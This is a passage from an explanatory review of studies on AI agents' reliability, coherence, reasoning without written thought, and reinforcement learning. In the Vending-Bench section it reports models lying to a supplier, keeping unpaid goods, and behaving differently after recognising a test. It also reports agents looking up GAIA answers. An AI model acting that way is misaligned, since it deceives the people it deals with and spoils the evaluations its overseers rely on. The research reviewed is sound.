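The token limit is also a weak explanation by Lawsen's own arithmetic. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens were enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. He therefore suggested that the models misjudged their limits and stopped too soon.

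In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first error usually came early. With eight disks it came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. This is hard to reconcile with Goedecke's claim that in every failure the model had declined to write out the moves. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of words, and it still failed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it solved 18% of puzzles of that size, so random slips were probably not the main cause of its failures. They dropped the impossible river crossings, but the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves, so neither declining to write out the moves nor a lack of space can easily explain those failures.

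*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the question of space directly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, each starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. But on river crossings that had a solution, the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The five-pair puzzle was much shorter but had very few valid solutions, which suggests that a longer answer is not always harder to find.

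Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined short stages with a supplied strategy. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the position that would follow. The software requested several answers for each step and accepted one when it had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often incorrect. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

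A model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers will make about 1,000 mistakes in a million steps. If it instead answers each step repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead, and its mistakes are independent, a wrong answer will win only about once in a billion steps. The whole run then has about a 99.9% chance of being perfect. In practice, mistakes were not always independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of answers, but voting still made the system much more reliable without changing the model.

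| Test | Strategy supplied | Moves requested at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | No | All | Failure at around 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues | Yes | All | Failure at about the same size |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | No | A short stage | Failure at around 8 disks |
| Lawsen | No | None, only a program | High accuracy at 15 disks |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | One, with voting | 20 disks solved |

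The tests used different models, so the table is not a controlled comparison, but voting alone cannot explain the last result. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per 1,000 moves. At that rate, it would complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks about 77% of the time without voting. The failures at eight disks therefore probably had less to do with choosing single moves than with keeping track of the method and the position through a long answer, which is closer to a lack of coherence than a lack of insight. The failures on three-pair river crossings look more like a weakness in reasoning.

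### A simulated year in business

In these puzzles one wrong move ruins the solution, but a business can survive many mistakes if someone notices them. Vending-Bench tests whether a model can stay coherent while running a vending machine business. In the original version, Backlund and Petersson gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day for the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218. A person with no experience of the task reached $844 after working on it for five hours.

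Sonnet did very well in some runs and very badly in others. In its best run, it tracked each product's stock and average sales and worked out that more people bought drinks at weekends. In its worst, it ended with $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. So Sonnet could run the business, but not reliably. Its breakdowns were not clearly linked to when its working memory filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

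Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, now runs a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September, averaged over several runs.

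| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the $500 it started with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. In the original test, every model had on average stopped selling before the end of its run. This is good evidence that coherence has improved, even though the two versions of the test differ. But the best models are also good at finding cheap suppliers and negotiating, and once several models can keep a business going for a year, their ranking depends more on these commercial skills.

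Dishonesty can affect the score as well. Andon Labs describes a run in which Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had been paying about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, made the most money.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, ranked only 12th in November. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and missed out on wholesale prices by placing only small orders. Its low rank seems to reflect suspicion and caution more than a loss of coherence.

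### Answering without written reasoning

The opposite kind of test prevents a model from writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises such a test from their paper *Think Fast* (2026), a joint project of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and several other groups. Their main concern is safety, because developers who monitor a model's written reasoning cannot see what it works out without writing. But the same measurements show how much a model can do in a single step.

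The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. The prompts and required answer formats stopped the models from writing out reasoning before they answered. They then fitted the kind of curve METR uses to the results, based on the time a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need for each question.

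GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. Models' horizons had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, and if that trend continues, they will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The older GPT-5 had a horizon about 45 times as long on METR's software tasks, where it could reason and use tools. The tasks are different, but the gap gives some idea of how much models depend on working at length.

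Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without relying on human timing. They had o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, try each question eight times, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions for which o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens. This 50% horizon, measured in o3-mini tokens, doubled every 437 days.

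Most of the questions in the main analysis need only a short answer, so steadier execution over many steps cannot explain much of this progress. Models must have improved at what they can do within a step, which may include knowledge as well as thinking, because some of the questions test factual recall. Sinha and colleagues also found that very large models could not add more than six numbers at once, which is a reason to be careful about what "three minutes" means. A model may instantly recognise an answer that takes a person three minutes to find, but fail at a sum that takes a person much less time.

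### Why one trend cannot be subtracted from the other

Ward and colleagues compare their result with a doubling time of 182 days for METR's software tasks, on which models can reason and act at length (METR has since reported even faster growth). At these two rates, the horizon would grow about fourfold in two years without written reasoning and about 16-fold with it. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then separated. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning in writing rather than from doing more in a single pass through the network.

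The faster trend includes new ability as well as more reliable execution, so it does not show that most of the gains were in reliability. The experiments on self-conditioning found that written reasoning makes a model's execution more reliable, but it also lets the model solve problems that it otherwise could not. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add seven numbers when it had to answer immediately, and more reliable execution alone would probably not have let it add 100.

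Better thinking within a step and better use of many steps are not independent, so subtracting one trend from the other, which would credit each with about half of the doublings, doesn't cleanly separate their effects. A model produces each piece of its written reasoning with the same kind of single pass that the restricted test measures. If it gets better at those passes, it will make fewer mistakes in a long chain of them, so some of the faster growth may be an indirect result of better thinking within each step.

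The two trends also come from different tasks. METR's tasks mostly involve writing and running software, which companies have trained their models heavily to do, while the 43 benchmarks cover a much wider range. Across those benchmarks, the doubling time varied from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. Answering immediately may also be unnatural for models trained to reason first, so the restricted test could understate their ability.

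Human timings are another source of error. For many of their questions, Ward and colleagues used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 instead of timing people. Their main estimate of the doubling time is 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Using only questions with measured times gives a similar estimate, 349 days, but widens the interval to 166 to 1,883 days. Both intervals include METR's estimate of 182 days, so the data are still compatible with equal rates of growth, even though the best estimates differ by a factor of two. The token measure has a narrower interval, 341 to 571 days, but METR has no matching figure for its own tasks.

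Larger budgets may also explain some of the faster growth. A model that must answer at once can use only a small, fairly fixed amount of computing on each question, while a model that may reason and act can use more if its developer or user pays for it. More spending does not always help, though. In Andon Labs' simulation, running GPT-6 Astra for a year cost $810 and running GPT-6 Sol for a year cost $104, but Sol earned 93% as much as Astra.

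A fairer comparison would give each model the same set of timed tasks with and without written reasoning, and fix how much it could spend on each attempt. This would be difficult with software tasks, because a model barred from reasoning before it answers can still reason in its code comments.

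## What happens when the same model repeats the same task

Running one model several times on the same task keeps the difficulty fixed. If some runs succeed and others fail, the model can do the task, but not reliably. If every run fails, the model may lack the ability, but a few failures can't prove this. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a 59% chance of failing five attempts in a row.

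### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues ran this kind of test on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

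Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team then changed the conditions in ways that should not matter. GPT-4o reworded every instruction five times, adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. Software injected faults, such as timeouts or server errors, into one in five of the agent's tool calls. In another set of runs, the tools returned the same information with different field names and date formats.

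Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The full consistency score also covers how much an agent's actions and costs vary from run to run. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

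Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on every run, but in different orders. They coped well with faults and changed formats. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to start with a different web search. An airline booking leaves less room for this because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

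The last models added to the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, all of them were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability improved much more slowly. Reliability again improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A model's consistency can also differ greatly between benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 consistency on one benchmark, and 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on the other.

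The study's original consistency formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. The final version corrected this, and a task that an agent solves four times out of five now scores 0.36. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, had reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% under the old formula. With the correction and the newer models, averages over the two benchmarks range from 55% to 87%.

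The team also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers. Each answer was in the same file as its question, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answers will be accurate and consistent without being good at the task, so the team blocked these routes before the runs that produced the final results.

### How new ability can lower the consistency score

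The score (2*p* − 1)² is lowest when *p*, the chance that a model solves a task, is one half. If the model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. The score returns to 1 if the model then learns to solve the task every time. A model that is gaining abilities can therefore appear to become less consistent, because it now sometimes solves tasks it used to always fail.

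Suppose an old model solves 30 of 100 tasks every time, 20 half the time and 50 never. A new model solves those 20 every time, and it solves 20 of the remaining 50 half the time.

| | Always solved | Solved half the time | Never solved | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% | 0.80 |
| New model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% | 0.80 |

The new model is dependable on every task where the old one was unreliable, yet the consistency score hasn't moved. The score can therefore stay flat even when reliability improves greatly on any fixed set of tasks.

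The Princeton results fit this argument. The least accurate agent succeeded on only 16.7% of attempts but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. The ten agents with accuracies between 27.6% and 71.1% had consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.73. The four most accurate agents, at 74.6% to 80%, scored from 0.81 to 0.87.

Consistency can be roughly corrected for accuracy. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, outcome consistency equals 1 − 4*v*. Here *v* is the average across tasks of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between runs of a task that the agent passes with probability *p*. If the agent's overall accuracy is *a*, the total variance in its results is *a*(1 − *a*). Dividing *v* by this total gives the share of the variation that comes from chance differences between runs, and the rest comes from differences between tasks. In Princeton's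 figures, chance accounts for 20% to 29% of the variation for the four most accurate agents and 27% to 45% for the other eleven. The most accurate agents therefore seem modestly more consistent, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

Another problem with the overall reliability score is that it barely rises when outcome consistency improves. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total, so an agent that went from 0.7 to a perfect 1 on it would raise its overall score by just 0.03. Most models also already score close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, which leaves little room for improvement on those.

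The settings may also have made the newer reasoning models look less reliable than they are. The team turned off the randomness in how a model chooses its words where it could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran on their default settings. The older models without reasoning therefore had one less source of variation. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

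Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate test even as models become more capable. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and an operator can plan around a fixed set of failures much more easily than around random ones. In their data, two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8% had outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.73, respectively. The consistency score is most informative when comparing agents of similar accuracy, like these two.

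The study therefore supports the practical conclusion that someone who switches to a newer agent will see fewer failures but still can't easily tell which runs will fail. On GAIA, models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at identifying the individual tasks they got wrong. The study doesn't show that models have gained new abilities but little steadiness, because its consistency score mixes the two.

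Rabanser and colleagues don't expect reliability to keep rising in a straight line, which would take it to 100% in about three years, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think agents that work alone where mistakes are serious need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

### Comparing a model's successes with its own failures

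Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used repeated runs to look for the cause of such failures. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in real applications such as Gmail, Notion and online shops. The tasks take about 20 rounds of tool use on average, and 22 models attempted each one three times. All three runs succeeded in 12.5% of model-task pairs, all three failed in 65%, and the results were mixed in the remaining 22.5%.

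These counts give some idea of how many failures come from unreliability. The mixed pairings contain 782 failed runs, and the pairings where the model failed every time contain 4,455, so only about 15% of all failures were on tasks that the same model solved on another attempt. The true share must be higher because three attempts are too few to catch every task a model can sometimes do. But on this benchmark, most failures looked like a lack of ability, or at least a very low chance of success.

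Lee also gives each model's results over the three attempts. Comparing models from the same company shows how each new release improved. In the last column, a task counts as solvable if the model solved it at least once.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Solvable tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% | 52% |
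| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.9% | 41.7% | 17.6% | 58% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 46.0% | 18.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 43.5% | 22.2% | 49% |

Gemini 3 Pro could do more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor and was much more dependable on them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved in the range of tasks it could solve. The share it solved at least once rose by 10 percentage points, but the share it solved every time rose by only about three. GPT-5.1 was hardly more accurate than GPT-5 and solved slightly fewer tasks at least once, but it solved more tasks on all three attempts. This looks like a gain in reliability alone, but the differences amount to only a handful of tasks and could be due to chance.

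Lee concludes that greater capability alone cannot make agents reliable, but the table only partly supports this. Across all 22 models, the stronger ones were generally more reliable, with mixed results on a smaller share of the tasks they could solve. That share was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least accurate model, and still 47% for Claude 4.5 Opus, the most accurate.

To see where runs went wrong, Lee worked out a consensus set of tools for each task, consisting of those that more than half of all successful runs had used. To avoid circular reasoning, the consensus for each model left out all runs by its own model family. The overlap between a run and the consensus is then:

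overlap = tools in both sets ÷ tools in either set

When a model had mixed results, its successful runs overlapped with the consensus by 0.06 more on average than its failed runs. This gap was too small to distinguish from zero halfway through the runs and became clear only near the end. A model was 22.7 percentage points more likely to call a tool outside the consensus if its previous call was also outside it. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which each departure from the usual approach makes another more likely.

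One of Lee's examples fits this account less well. The model GLM-4.6 had to create a project milestone from structured data. Its successful run took six steps. A failed run began with the same five steps, then fetched the data as a web page, made 32 more calls outside the consensus and ended without writing the required file. The run went wrong at a single point, about a sixth of the way through, and the model never recovered. Whether the decline is sudden or gradual, this is a failure of coherence, because the model completed the same task in another run.

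Unusual tool choices may also be a result of failure rather than a cause. An agent that has made a mistake may try other tools because its usual approach has stopped working, and this too would produce a gap that appears late in the run. Lee argues that runs of the same model on the same task differ only by chance, which rules out differences in the model and the task as explanations. But an earlier mistake, such as a badly written search, could still lead to both odd tool choices and failure. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could be responsible, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the usual tools.

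Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap when they are three-quarters complete would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate is untested and assumes that restarted runs would use tools as successful runs do. A monitor would also have to estimate when a live run was three-quarters complete.

### Reminders that leave the model unchanged

Researchers can test such explanations more directly by intervening during runs. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) did this by adding rules to the harness, without retraining the model or changing the user's instructions. Agarwal and Jain are co-founders of Failproof AI, which develops the software that applied the rules, so they have a financial interest in the result.

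The rules came from studying failed runs. In one common failure, an agent wrote a working server, checked that it answered and declared the job finished, but the server shut down as soon as the agent's session ended. The corresponding rule applies when an agent tries to stop while its server would still shut down with the session. It adds an instruction to restart the server so that it outlives the session and to check it again. Most rules add a short instruction like this one. Two block a command instead, for example to stop an agent from opening a damaged database before copying it.

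Agarwal and Jain tested the rules on 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna, Terra and Sol, from cheapest to most expensive. Each version attempted every task twice with the rules and twice without.

| Model | Solved at least once, without → with rules | Solved both times, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 69.0% → 72.4% | 50.6% → 54.0% |
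| Terra | 73.6% → 80.5% | 55.2% → 60.9% |
| Sol | 86.2% → 87.4% | 64.4% → 73.6% |

For Sol, the rules raised repeated success by 9.2 percentage points and best-of-two success by only 1.2, as expected from a gain in reliability alone. But of the other two versions, Luna gained equally on both measures, and Terra gained slightly more on best-of-two success. Each version had its own set of rules, and Sol's were much broader. They took effect on 81 of the 87 tasks and raised the cost by 48%. Two attempts per task also give noisy results, and none of the three gains in average success was clearly distinguishable from chance.

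A smaller randomised experiment with Terra provides better evidence that the content of the rules mattered. Agarwal and Jain compared the rules with several alternatives on the 14 tasks where the rules applied, with 28 attempts per condition. One alternative was a sham that interrupted the agent at the same moments with a general request to review its work.

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
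|---|---|
| Specific rules | 17 |
| No intervention | 11 |
| Sham at the same moments | 10 |
| Always told to verify | 11 |
| Asked to reconsider | 12 |

A general request to check its work did little for the agent, but a specific reminder appears to have helped. With the reminder, the agent took the recommended precaution in 22 of the 24 attempts that the researchers could code automatically, compared with 11 to 14 in the other conditions. Its success rate was 25 percentage points higher with the real rules than with the sham rules (95% confidence interval 7 to 46), though a second statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold. The researchers had developed the rules on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules would help with new ones.

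The agent sometimes took the precaution without a reminder, so it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it reliably. Reminders can help only when the agent already has a method that works. On one task, the rule made the agent compare its program with the original, as it should, but both attempts still failed because the agent could not write an equivalent program.

In a separate test of the server rule, Sol failed all three attempts to set up a server for Python packages without the rule and succeeded on all three with it. By the usual reading of pass@3, the model had gained a new ability, although its weights had not changed. Its outcome consistency was 1 in both cases, so that score would not have shown the improvement. When a model always fails a task, neither measure shows whether the task is beyond it or whether one piece of advice would let it succeed.

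### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues asked what kind of errors models make, using their split between bias and variance, whereas the studies so far mainly count successes. For a single pass-or-fail test with success rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the rest of the failure rate is bias. The researchers scored programming tasks this way, using the separate tests each program had to pass. For multiple-choice questions, they asked models to give a probability for each option. Bias then measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far single answers are from that average.

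In the summer of 2025, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would object to being switched off. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically and causing something like an industrial accident.

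The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the team also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share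 of the remaining error.

The project grew out of the "hot mess" theory, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, proposed in 2023. In his survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This is weak evidence about how AI systems behave, because people may call a large company incoherent for having many complicated goals, even if it pursues them more effectively than a thermostat pursues its single goal.

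### The dispute over "incoherence"

Critics objected that the paper gave "incoherence" a technical meaning but drew conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. In ordinary use, an incoherent agent loses track of its goal or works against itself. The paper's measure compares the final results of separate runs and calculates how much of the error comes from variation between them, regardless of how large the error is. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, while a superb model whose very rare mistakes differ from one another comes close to 1. Bias is also a poor measure of whether a model is pursuing the wrong goal, since a small model may get a question wrong every time simply because it doesn't know the answer.

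The ratio can be a misleading measure of reliability. Suppose an old model always fails 40 of 100 tasks, solves 20 half the time and always solves the other 40. One new model gains abilities but is still just as inconsistent on 20 tasks. Another gains the same abilities but is inconsistent on only 10.

| | Always fails | Solves half the time | Always solves | Total error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
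|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 10% |
| New model, equally unsteady | 5 | 20 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 33% |
| New model, steadier | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 25% |

The last model makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, and its results vary half as much from run to run. But its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from this variation, rose from 10% to 25% because the errors it repeats on every run fell even more.

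Another objection is that comparing long and short runs on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers more variable. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one could make almost any of them seem plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. A model may also reason for longer on runs where it is unsure, in which case uncertainty would explain both the length and the variable answers.

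One of the paper's experiments supports this doubt. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors more variable, the larger allowance should have increased error-incoherence. They suggest that the larger allowance gave models more chance to go back and correct mistakes.

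After the criticism, the researchers revised the paper and their summary of it. They now call the measure error-incoherence, to distinguish it from other meanings of coherence. In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues explain that they care more about what errors look like than about how often they occur, and they describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. They still consider its link with longer reasoning and action their most robust finding, and still see that link as evidence that future failures may look more like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

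Knowing whether a model's errors repeat or vary still helps in deciding how to fix them. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but left the bias unchanged. Extra attempts can therefore compensate for varying errors in a model that usually leans toward the right answer, but not for a mistake it makes every time. Averaging also works much better for questions than for actions, because it can't undo an email that an agent has already sent or a file it has already deleted.

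## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or makes it dependable

Repeated attempts can also show what a model gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Researchers test the model before training (the base model) and after training on the same problems, and compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If only pass@1 rises, training has made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. If pass@k also rises when *k* is large, the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

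Suppose a base model has a 0.3 probability of solving each of 60 problems on a single attempt, and a 0.02 probability of solving each of another 40. After training, these probabilities become 0.7 and 0.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 42% |
| 4 | 49% | 60% |
| 16 | 71% | 60% |
| 64 | 89% | 60% |

The trained model scores more than twice as high on a single attempt. But the base model is ahead when each gets seven or more attempts, because it occasionally solves the 40 hard problems and the trained model never does. Researchers call this change of lead a crossover, and they call training that produces it sharpening. They would call it expansion if training had instead raised the chance of solving each hard problem from 0.02 to 0.1 per attempt, which would have raised pass@64 to almost 100%.

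### The result that started the dispute

The dispute began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and questions about images.

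The trained models also solved very few new problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its scores on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set.

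| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Later steps raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. In a comparison of six training algorithms, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three finished slightly above the base model. The evidence that pass@256 falls is therefore stronger for long training with one algorithm than for RLVR in general.

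Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Part of their evidence is that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they measured this for only two problems. Even if they are right about the limit, RLVR could still make models much more reliable. The base model could solve 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, while no RLVR algorithm got above about 28% on the first attempt.

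### Why rare solutions disappear

Most of these experiments used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. The score that guides training is:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so training makes the correct solution more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 92% of its groups of eight contain no correct solution.

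Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that training loses rare solutions to hard problems because updates from easier problems keep changing the network while the hard problems contribute almost nothing. A rare solution may vanish before training has reinforced it. The problems most at risk, which Zhou calls boundary problems, are those the base model solves on fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). In Zhou's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 percentage points.

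Zhou also tested a remedy. Before training on a problem, the software samples eight attempts from the base model. If at least one succeeds, training proceeds as usual. If none does, the software only discourages the model being trained from drifting from the base model on that problem. On the full test set, averaged over three training runs, pass@1 was 29.0% with the remedy and 25.1% with ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 was 73.0% with the remedy and 68.3% without it, compared with 69.1% for the base model. So the loss may be avoidable without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

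These figures should be treated with caution. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems, but an appendix gives a total of only 201 lost problems of all kinds. Both numbers cannot be right if the two tables count the same set of problems. Zhou's scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal place, even though Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps and theirs reached those scores after 150. Zhou's results should therefore not count as an independent replication.

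Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical argument that some loss is unavoidable. Liu treats a model as choosing at random among a fixed set of strategies, which it shares across all problems. The chance of solving problem *x* is:

*p*(*x*) = sum over strategies *j* of *w*(*j*) × *q*(*x*, *j*)

Here *w*(*j*) is how often the model uses strategy *j*, and *q*(*x*, *j*) is how often that strategy solves problem *x*. Training increases the share of strategies with high average success. Because the shares must add up to 1, the model uses other strategies less often.

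For example, suppose one strategy solves all 60 algebra problems in a test, another solves all 40 geometry problems, and neither solves any of the other kind. A model that uses the algebra strategy on 60% of its attempts at any problem, and the geometry strategy on the rest, has a pass@1 of 52%. If training raises the algebra strategy's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 58%, but the chance of solving any given geometry problem in one attempt falls from 40% to 10%, and pass@4 falls from 93% to 74%.

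The theorem needs two assumptions to reach this result in general. The first is that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any training that raises pass@1 must then make some problem harder for the model. The second is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. If both hold, the base model must overtake the trained one at some value of *k*. Without the first assumption, training may raise pass@1 without making any problem harder. For example, two specialist strategies might each solve their own kind of problem every time and the other's kind 90% of the time, while a generalist solves both kinds 96% of the time. A model that splits its attempts evenly between the specialists solves each kind 95% of the time, so shifting to the generalist improves its success on both.

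Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this follows largely from the theory's assumption that the strategies stay fixed. Real training changes the whole network, so it could make a model better at carrying out a strategy or combine two strategies into a new one. Liu did not train a model to test the theory. The main data come from Zhou's published scores, so they add little independent evidence.

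### Whether the curves really cross

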